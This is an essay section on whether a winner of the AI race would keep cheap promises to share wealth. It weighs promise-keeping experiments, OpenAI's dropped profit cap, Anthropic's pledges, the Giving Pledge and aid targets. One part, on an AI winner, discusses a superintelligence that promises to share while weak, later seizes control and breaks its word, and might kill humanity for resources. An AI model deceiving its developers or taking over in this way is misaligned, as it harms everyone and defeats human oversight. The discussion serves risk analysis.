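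Ideologies and religions can have the same effect, because there is always somewhere else to spread them. Commenters on the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* disagreed about how long such aims would last. One doubted that dogmatic settlers in space would keep the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years. Another thought that believers might tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as people competed to prove their loyalty. Some research goals, such as curing the known diseases, will eventually be met, but others, such as exploring as much mathematics as possible, will always need more computers.

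Forethought says that near-linear aims are very unusual today, and that the people who have them are unusually likely to be altruists. It expects more people to have them in future, partly because people who become very rich turn their attention to whatever wants remain unsatisfied. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, also from Forethought, calls linear preferences "reasonably likely". These are judgements, and the evidence from today's rich is thin. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, yet they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that much greater wealth won't make people much more generous. But we can't tell from these figures why billionaires give so little. They may still have expensive plans for the rest, or they may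 not care much about giving it away.

People with linear aims can sometimes gain by cooperating. Forethought imagines a society in which everyone, without an agreement, would spend everything on simulated copies of themselves. Each person values a unit of some common good a thousandth as much as a unit of their own copies. But if they all agree to fund the common good, each gets a million times as much of it as they would have had of their own copies, and so ends up a thousand times better off. This might persuade many moderately rich people to share, but it can't do much to persuade an AI winner, because nobody else has comparable resources to contribute.

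### Rich recipients and a far richer winner

If linear aims are a serious possibility, a fixed-amount pledge looks like the safer promise to ask for, because its cost doesn't grow with the winner's fortune and for most winners it shrinks. But the pledge is cheap because it transfers so little. After million-fold growth, a winner that had promised everyone $40,000 a year could keep its promise fully and still have 99.9996% of everything.

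In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that started a dispute over whether anyone should be content with such a division. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, which Scott Alexander helped write and summarises in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040, so no single AI winner emerges. Every American receives a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. The dividend is tied to the production of computing power, so it grows with the economy much as a percentage pledge would.

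The epilogue deals with the ownership of space. Alexander says the forecasters kept this material out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions for galaxies. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space that they can sell, and some of the rich buy other people's galaxies. Inequalities from before advanced AI can then become permanent.

The LessWrong critic who fears that people with fewer galaxies will die sooner blames that outcome on letting people sell their claims. He would ban such sales and leave most of space unallocated so that later generations could decide who gets it. He also worries that if people expect the division to be permanent, they will have a strong incentive to grab what they can beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might delay their share.

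Russia's voucher program in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent for claims that people can sell. Forethought recounts that the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth. But one commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that this would happen with space, because everyone would own about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

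Defenders of a lopsided division reply that the recipients would still be rich in absolute terms. They argue that someone with a long life, excellent healthcare and $1.6 million a year would have little to complain about, even if another person owned the Andromeda galaxy. Alexander made the same point when he told his anxious readers they could have a moon. The LessWrong critic agrees with much of this and would be grateful for the future in the scenario, which he considers better than at least 95% of the futures he expects. He objects only to treating its inequality as acceptable.

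The reply is convincing about food, housing and comfort. But as a general defence of tiny pledges, it relies on extra wealth soon ceasing to matter to the recipients, and it is hard to maintain that they wouldn't miss the other 99.9996% but the winner would. If extra wealth soon stops mattering to the recipients, the same is probably true of a winner with ordinary human tastes, who could then give away half of its galaxies and barely notice. If galaxies can buy something well worth having, such as a much longer life, then the recipients are missing out on it too.

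The defence works better when the winner and the recipients want different things. In an example from Forethought, most people have fairly conventional hopes for the future, which the Milky Way could satisfy, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get almost everything they want. An AI winner that shared the minority's aims could promise everyone else a single galaxy, and they might be fully satisfied. But because its aims are linear, the winner would give up just as much value by handing over that galaxy as if it had owned only two.

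## If keeping the promise is cheap, what would make the winner keep it?

The winner needs a reason to keep its promise even if doing so costs almost nothing. People who keep promises voluntarily may care about the recipients, dislike breaking their word or want to think well of themselves. They may also want to protect their reputation or do business with the same people again. Winning the AI race would weaken these last two motives the most, because they usually matter only while other people have something to offer.

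### What other people could still offer

A firm usually keeps its small promises because customers and suppliers would hear if it broke them. Game theorists study this kind of restraint with the prisoner's dilemma. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a version in which two prisoners each face two years in jail. Either can inform on the other, which takes a year off the informer's sentence and adds two years to the other prisoner's. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they serve three years each instead of two. When the same two players repeat the game many times, staying silent can be the better choice, because a player who informs in one round can expect retaliation in the next. That deterrent disappears in the final round if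 the players know it is the final one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that real dealings sometimes reach a final round, when one side becomes strong enough to betray the other safely. European powers, for example, broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them. The winner of the AI race would by definition be in that position towards everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people often cooperate even then, but something other than fear of retaliation must motivate them.

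The prospect of future dealings is no more reliable as a reason for the winner to keep its promise. Yudkowsky has compared buying sunlight from a superintelligence with trying to get $77 out of Bernard Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he will pay that much only if he can't get one more cheaply elsewhere. A winner whose machines can make anything likewise has little reason to pay people well for their work. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, which economists call comparative advantage, but Yudkowsky answers that the weaker side may still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

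A winner might still have reason to care whether others trust it. People in a winning company need to trust one another, and a chief executive who breaks a public promise gives colleagues a reason to doubt his private ones. This would restrain him only for as long as he needed those colleagues. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence might look after people in order to seem trustworthy to aliens, or to whoever runs the simulation it may be living in. Even a reason that sounds this far-fetched can matter when keeping the promise takes so little of the winner's wealth. For a winner that values every unit of wealth equally, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as the certain loss of a millionth of it. A millionth is about 2,200 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But the winner would know nothing about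 what such an observer wanted, and could as easily imagine one that rewarded ruthlessness.

### Experiments with promises that nobody enforces

The other motives don't depend on what anyone can do to the winner, and economists have tested how strong they are. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and had each pair play a game once for real money. Player A could stay out, in which case both players got $5. If A went in, player B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it landed on one. Sharing cost B $4 and gave A $10 on average. If A ended up with nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or the die had landed on one. In some sessions, one of the players could send the other a written message first.

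In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) offered 192 students in Jena the same choice in euros. His setup looks more like an AI race because the students made their promises before they knew who would have the power to decide. Two students chatted by computer, and most of them promised to share. Chance then picked one of them to decide alone. Half of the deciders then learned that they had a new partner, and they could read what someone else had promised that partner. The recipients never learned whether a switch had happened, so they had no reason to expect less from a new decider than from the one they had talked to.

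| Experiment | Situation | Deciders who shared |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, $5 each if A stays out | No messages | 44% |
| | B could write to A | 67% |
| | A could write to B | 39% |
| Santa Barbara, $7 each if A stays out | No messages | 25% |
| | B could write to A | 49% |
| Jena | Decider had promised this partner | 73% |
| Jena | Decider had promised someone else, and someone else had promised this partner | 54% |
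| Jena | Decider had promised nothing and kept the same partner | 52% |

In Santa Barbara, letting B write to A raised the rate of sharing by more than 20 percentage points in both versions of the game. Across the two versions, 79% of the B's who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. That gap probably overstates the effect of promising, since people who already intend to share may be more likely to promise.

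*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun of the experiment that used a double-blind procedure, in case the participants had behaved well because the experimenters were observing them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. This is encouraging for the abundance argument, since an AI winner may have no observer whose opinion can hurt it.

### Guilt, or a dislike of breaking one's word?

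Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt about letting people down. In their model, B feels guilty if A gets less than B thinks A was expecting. Call the chance of sharing that B thinks A expects τ, and B's sensitivity to guilt γ. Sharing is worth $10 to A on average, so by taking the $14 B disappoints A by 10τ dollars, and feels guilt equivalent to losing 10γτ dollars. B shares if

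14 − 10γτ < 10,

which means that γτ must be greater than 0.4. A player who thinks A is sure of being paid will share if disappointing A by a dollar feels worse than losing 40 cents. If B thinks A sees only a one-in-four chance, it has to feel worse than losing $1.60.

Suppose sharing cost B a thousandth as much but was still worth the same to A. The thresholds would fall to 0.04 cents and 0.16 cents, and only a very callous player would still refuse. The abundance argument needs motives to work this way. But in this model, guilt depends on what the recipients expect. If everyone is sure that the winner will break its promise, breaking it disappoints nobody and causes no guilt. The winner could lower expectations itself by spending a few years telling people that the promise had always been unrealistic.

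Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own promises as such, and the results suggest that expectations aren't the main explanation. Deciders believed that recipients expected about as much from them after a switch as before it, yet 73% shared with the person they had promised and only 54% with a person somebody else had promised. Someone else's promise made no detectable difference to whether they shared. A later variant of the Santa Barbara game had results consistent with this. When a message never reached player A, 39% of the B's who had promised to share still did so, against 11% of those who hadn't promised, although here too the promisers may have been more generous to begin with.

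If Vanberg is right, a winner could have a reason to keep its promise even after the public had stopped expecting it to. But his result also suggests that a company's later leaders may feel little obligation to keep a promise their predecessors made.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) argues that Vanberg's experiment tested informal agreements rather than one-sided promises. If the United States and China each promised to share with the other, their pact would resemble Vanberg's experiment. Anthropic's pledge to the public is one-sided, since the public hasn't promised anything in return, so the better comparison is the Santa Barbara game, in which only B had anything to promise.

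### From four dollars to a galaxy

The experiments undermine the view that people keep unenforced promises only out of self-interest. They were also a fairly hard test in one respect, because a player who shared gave up $4 out of $14, or 29% of what she could have had. Abundance could make a pledge of a fixed amount a vastly smaller fraction of the winner's wealth. If so many students would give up 29% to keep their word, presumably many more people would give up a millionth.

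In other respects, keeping a promise was easier for the students than it might be for an AI winner. They made a promise to one person and kept or broke it in the same session, whereas a winner might have made its promise decades earlier, to billions of people it had never met. The students were also equals, and in Jena each knew that chance could have put the other in charge. A winner might believe that it had earned its position and that the people waiting for money had contributed nothing. According to *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, people have often failed to act honourably when one side had much more power than the other, and cultures differ on whether promises to strangers and foreigners count.

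The students also went back afterwards to living among people who had taught them to keep promises and still expected them to. Someone with lasting power over everyone else might slowly lose the habit. No laboratory experiment can reproduce those conditions, and we don't know how quickly the habit would disappear.

Finally, even in these conditions, 21% of people in Santa Barbara broke their promises, as did 27% of the deciders in Jena who still faced the person they had promised. These rates are averages over many people, but the AI race would have one winner, who could be someone who breaks promises. The race might also favor people who are willing to break promises while competing, in which case the rates among students would understate the risk.

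### Would the winner treat us as Arnault treats strangers?

Yudkowsky used the example of Arnault and the $77 in 2024 only to argue that being able to afford something is not a reason to do it. He stressed that he wasn't accusing Arnault of never having done any good. He added that if a machine did care about us, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to keep us alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

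Rich people do give money away, unlike the indifferent machines Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter estimated that Arnault had given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the share of his wealth Yudkowsky asked about. But Arnault chose where that money went, and it would come to about a cent each if it were split among everyone alive. Yudkowsky first used Bill Gates as his example and granted that Gates gives to charity, but said he does so for his own purposes. Donations like these are good evidence that a human winner would give to causes of its own, but weaker evidence that it would give to any particular group of people.

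Unlike a stranger's request to Arnault, a promise singles out the people who are to benefit, and the Santa Barbara experiment offers some evidence that this makes a difference. When A, who stood to benefit, could write to B, only 39% of the B's shared, no more than when there were no messages. When B could write, and so could promise to share, 67% shared.

Others reply that even a very slight concern for people would be enough. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them for the energy and materials they use, or to stop them building a rival. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, responded that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference about whether people live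 or die would decide what the AI does. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that to protect nature, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of this.

The reply is persuasive about very small sums, and human winners seem more likely than machines to have the slight concern for people that it requires. But it gives little reason to expect a winner to keep larger pledges. A winner that cares about people just enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them will not hand over the 5% that Anthropic has promised, which is 50 million times as much.

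Keeping the promise could also become harder. Another commenter pointed out that food and air are easy to provide only while there is a habitable planet to supply them. If the winner were taking the Earth apart for raw materials, keeping one person alive would mean building an artificial habitat, and a winner that had cared enough to provide food and air might not care enough to do that.

### When the winner is itself an AI

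So far we have mostly assumed that people would control the winner. But a superintelligent AI might promise, while it was still weak, to share the universe with its developers, and later take control from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should accept such a bargain, because the AI wouldn't keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace people's sense of honour to our ancestors, who dealt with the same neighbours again and again and so benefited from a reputation for honesty. People could hardly have evolved to work out in each case whether a betrayal would damage their reputation. It was easier to evolve a general dislike of cheating, so people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same shortcut. Without it, the AI could keep its word while that was useful and then break it without reluctance.

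Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that makes a promise sincerely might not keep it later. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four, and a superintelligence might feel the same about its earlier promises. The people making the deal couldn't tell in advance whether the AI would keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car for $8,000, when a working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing. He should buy only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and a clever dealer who notices that he can't tell the difference will show him the broken ones.

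In theory, a promise can still influence what happens later if each side can check how the other will reason when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has studied computer programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might be able to check each other's reasoning, but humans don't understand AI systems nearly well enough to do so. Humans can't check how a chief executive will reason either, so part of this argument applies to human winners too.

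Christiano rejects such confidence about how an advanced AI would think. He argues that preferences form messily, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it in many ways. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce this concern. People probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources, and an AI that had learned from us might feel the same about humanity. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring once it becomes superintelligent, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

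Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. But the optimists are hoping for much less than an AI that keeps a generous promise. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, humanity survives and lives well on a tiny allocation while the AI takes nearly everything else. A commenter there thought even this outcome was fragile, because an AI with slightly less concern for people would let them die out, and one with slightly more would give them a real say. Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. If an AI promised people half of the universe, there would be a considerably stronger case for expecting it to feed them than for expecting it to give them the half.

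### Slight motives against paying

If slight motives decide whether the winner shares when it would give up little by sharing, then a slight motive against sharing can stop it. Christiano makes this point about AI systems, which he says might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be in too much of a hurry to leave it habitable, or "just not like humans very much".

Human winners can also have feelings of this kind. Suppose a winner values keeping its word at 0.001, and paying would cost it 0.00001. It should pay. But suppose it also resents the recipients, perhaps because they protested against it during the race, and seeing them prosper would bother it by 0.002. It then breaks its promise, and would do so even if it were a million times richer, because the resentment belongs in *K*, the part of the cost that has nothing to do with resources.

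Kindness can have the same effect. Soares observes that people who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it profoundly, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. A winner might feel similarly protective towards people. It might promise everyone an income to spend as they like, then decide they would be happier with free therapy and no access to gambling. Both plans could cost the same, so the winner's wealth would give it no reason to choose the one it promised.

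### Deciding what the promise meant

A winner might also persuade itself that it was keeping its promise when it wasn't. The wish to think well of itself can survive victory, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's power. But that wish only gives the winner a reason to keep the promise as it understands it. Ordinarily, a court or an angry customer can challenge a self-serving interpretation, but the winner of the AI race would decide for itself whether it had kept its word.

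Cheap promises are particularly easy to reinterpret, partly because a developer has little reason to be precise about an obligation it doesn't expect to have to meet. Anthropic has promised a fund for the public benefit but hasn't settled who will choose the beneficiaries. If the winner chose them, it could sincerely conclude that its own research benefited the public most and spend the fund on that. Even a promise of $40,000 a year for everyone doesn't specify what the money will buy, and the winner would decide that if its machines made everything and it set the prices.

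In a comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the post's author describes a very stingy superintelligence that lets everyone now alive die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. If it had promised only to preserve humanity, it could claim to have kept its promise.

The experiments can't show how people behave when a promise is this vague, because a player who promised to roll the die had no doubt about what would count as keeping the promise.

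## How have the rich and powerful treated promises they could afford?

The students in those experiments kept or broke promises worth a few dollars. Companies, billionaires and governments have promised to share far more, often when they could easily afford it. OpenAI's promise most resembles an AI winner's, because the company wrote it to apply if it became extraordinarily rich.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

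OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but would limit their returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. In an example from TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it.

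Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. OpenAI expected that if it did succeed, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff, and nearly all of the gains would go to the nonprofit. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap was easy to accept because it seemed unlikely to apply.

OpenAI's promise also had better legal protection than most promises to share. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could hold the nonprofit's directors to its purpose. But OpenAI left itself some freedom to adapt by warning that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

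The cap may have started to rise before OpenAI dropped it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

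OpenAI had in effect replaced a promise of everything above a ceiling with a promise of a percentage. To see how this affected the nonprofit's prospects, suppose that the caps for all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion, ignoring the warrant.

| Total gains to distribute | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
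| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is spectacularly successful. The $1 trillion total for the caps is only an illustration, since OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor. A different total would change the break-even point, which is always about 1.35 times the combined caps, but not the pattern. The warrant would make up some of the nonprofit's shortfall if OpenAI is spectacularly successful, though OpenAI describes the warrant's size only as "significant".

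### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the decision in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He also expected that making AI available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he said the new arrangement would be "a more understandable structure" for a company of OpenAI's size. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a summary of a letter the company sent that month, OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit's oversight had put investors off.

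Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, gave a reason that had more to do with the public. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited many years for its first payment, and might have received nothing if OpenAI had turned out to be merely a very good business.

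Altman's point about many companies is less convincing. If no developer is going to dominate, gains beyond the caps are less likely, so keeping the promise should cost investors less. Investors evidently still cared about the chance of an enormous return. If Altman is wrong and OpenAI does win the race, it will have given up the promise it made for that case.

In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the change in an open letter to the two attorneys general, Not for Private Gain (2025). After OpenAI revised its plan in May, the group replied that dropping the cap would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors (Not For Private Gain, 2025). It was even more concerned about enforcement. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form OpenAI was adopting, have to balance the company's mission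 against its shareholders' interests. Only large shareholders can sue them for neglecting the mission, and the group knew of no reported case in which any had done so. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the campaign group Public Citizen also asked the attorneys general to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

Outside pressure won some concessions, though it didn't save the cap. OpenAI had considered ending the nonprofit's control of the company, but kept it after hearing from civic leaders and both attorneys general. The final terms also let the foundation replace the company's directors at any time, a power critics had worried it might not get.

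OpenAI was still a long way from a windfall when it made the change. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reports that it lost $39 billion in 2025, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that it was on course to burn another $45 billion in 2026. Measured by valuation, the cap was closer. If the company was worth around $3 billion in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would have put the earliest investors near their limit, ignoring dilution from later investment.

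The abundance argument is about what keeping a promise would cost a developer that has already won. OpenAI's promise didn't last that long, because keeping it would have made it harder to raise money during the race. So even if abundance would make the winner keep its promise, the winner may have already abandoned that promise rather than lose investors.

The OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is 0.025% of its year-end assets, an unfair comparison because it began the year with only $14 million and received its shares in late October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in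 *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved grants are much more than it gave away in 2025, but still only 0.6% of its assets at the end of that year.

### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge that appeared to be worth $21 billion at the start of 2026. By October their shares were worth about $99 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In November Anthropic listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

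The amount each founder would have left also rose, from about $740 million to about $4 billion. Whether this makes the promise easier to keep depends on what the founders want. A founder who mainly wants to live well will hardly notice the difference between $4 billion and the whole stake of about $20 billion. One who wants to decide how the world spends its money on AI safety might care a lot about the difference, but could pursue that aim while keeping the promise, since the founders choose the charities.

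Nobody can make the founders keep their pledges, which Anthropic described in its listing documents as "voluntary" and "revocable", terms Canelakes (2026) discusses in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom, and they may use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors commit money to charity now and recommend recipients later. A founder could also give away 98% of his or her shares and still help decide how the founders' special block of votes is cast, according to *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* on the Chinese-language newspaper site 世界新聞網.

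Anthropic's own fund is a separate promise. The fund's 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion at the listing. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose a wholly owned limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. A private foundation would have had to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the drawback of this flexibility is that decisions stay with the company and transparency is voluntary. Anthropic has said that it will report on the fund's activities and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

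Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate, and about half of its employees take part, according to its announcement as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). It expects about a fifth of its shares to go to the public good through this program, the fund, and the founders' pledges. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to judge any of this.

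Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of the company's public mission will come if it "becomes costly". The founders' pledges are a closer test of the abundance argument, because each founder could keep the promise and remain a billionaire. If several of them abandoned it anyway, that would be strong evidence that being able to afford a promise isn't enough. If they all keep it, that will be weaker evidence for the abundance argument, because they have other reasons to follow through. They made the promise when the company was young, are famous for having made it, and work alongside thousands of people who are giving away shares of their own. An AI winner might not have any of those reasons.

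### How many billionaires have kept the Giving Pledge?

In 2010 Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, a promise by wealthy people to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Nearly 260 people and families had joined by the end of 2025, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Altman joined in 2024. The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge* notes that the pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force, and that critics complain there is little oversight of whether members follow through.

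*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, found that only one couple among the living original American signatories, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away half of their wealth. It judged that eight of the 22 signatories who had died had fulfilled the pledge. The wealth of the original American members had risen by 283% over 15 years, and much of what they gave went to private foundations.

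Judging by these numbers, keeping the promise would probably have required little sacrifice. A fortune that grows by 283% ends up 3.83 times as large, so someone who gave away half on the first day and earned the same return on the rest would still have finished with almost twice their original fortune.

The pledge allows people to give in their wills, so a living signatory can't yet have broken it. A business owner may also do more good by letting a company grow and giving later. Money in a foundation has permanently left the donor's personal fortune, even if the foundation spends it slowly. These are fair defenses of the living signatories, and a count made after 15 years was bound to find most promises unfinished. They are much weaker defenses of the 14 signatories who, by the institute's count, died without having given away half their wealth.

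Delay matters more for an AI winner than for a billionaire, whose deadline is death. Companies and states have no natural lifespan, and a person with very advanced medicine might not have one either. A winner could always say that its fortune was still growing and that it would do more good by paying later. If the promise had no date, the winner might never have to admit breaking it.

Elon Musk, who signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, shows how a donor can give and still keep control of the money. His foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, but more than $310 million of it went to another nonprofit he founded, which runs schools in Texas, according to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). Schools are a good use of charitable money, but the foundation's total giving was only 2.5% of its roughly $16 billion in assets. American private foundations generally have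 to distribute about 5% a year, although they can make up a shortfall the following year. Without that rule, Musk's foundation would have had less reason to give anything, and an AI winner would face no such rule.

Some very rich people have voluntarily given away nearly everything. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and by the time he died he had given away about $350 million, the bulk of his fortune. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money in railways, could also afford to be generous, but he gave comparatively little apart from $1 million to found a university. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The winner of the AI race could give away most of its wealth or keep it.

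### A promise of seventy cents in every hundred dollars

Governments have made a promise that is much smaller relative to their means. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on foreign aid by the middle of the decade. Most accepted the target, though the United States never committed to it. No outside body could punish a country for missing it, so compliance depended on voters at home.

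In 2024 the wealthy donors in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gave $212 billion in aid, or 0.33% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's preliminary figures. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached 0.7%. The OECD expected aid to fall by a further 9 to 17% in 2025, as several of the largest donors cut their aid budgets.

The donors' share was also about a third of 1% in 1970. Income per person in the rich countries has more than doubled since then, but they still give about the same fraction of it. If giving got easier as people got richer, we would expect the fraction to have risen. People with logarithmic utility would give a roughly constant fraction, but a simpler explanation that also fits is that most voters don't care very much about foreign aid.

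Britain first met the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, and in 2015 Parliament tried to bind the country to it by making it a legal duty. But the only penalty for missing it was that a minister had to explain the failure to Parliament, and the law ruled out any challenge in court. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Britain could have afforded 0.7% in both years, but the government considered other uses of the money more urgent, and the people who lost out couldn't vote in British elections.

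The four countries that meet the target give the abundance argument some support. Norway and Sweden have given at least 0.7% in most years since the 1970s, though no foreign power forced them to. Many other rich countries give half as much. Norway and Sweden differ from them mostly in what their voters and politicians want, and the abundance argument likewise depends on the AI winner wanting to share.

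### Vaccines that arrived late

Countries can fail to keep a promise even when keeping it would cost almost no money. In June 2021 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, promised to give poorer countries a billion doses of Covid vaccine over the following year. The United States was then paying about $7 a dose for the vaccines it planned to donate. At that price a billion doses would cost $7 billion, less than 0.02% of what the seven countries produced in a year.

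The first deliveries were slow. In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, calculated that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised by then, or 14%. Many doses arrived too close to their expiry date to be useful, and poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them in December alone. Deliveries improved in 2022. In June the G7 said it had exceeded its promise by providing more than 1.175 billion doses, although campaigners counted more pledges and found that much of the total was still missing. The United States alone had promised at least 1.1 billion doses and eventually delivered fewer than 700 million, partly because demand had fallen by the time supplies were plentiful.

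Vaccine doses were harder for governments to give up in 2021 than their price suggests. They were scarce, and a government that shipped them abroad might have had to make its own citizens wait. Once a government had more than it could use, sharing became easy, as the abundance argument predicts. But by then many of the intended recipients had already caught the disease.

The winner of the AI race might have plenty of money and still be short of computing power. In the first months after it pulls ahead, it might want all of its computing power for research or defence, even if it expected to have a million times as much within a few years. People who needed medicine in those months could die before the winner had any computers to spare, even if it could easily keep its promise later.

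### Why the United States paid for the Marshall Plan

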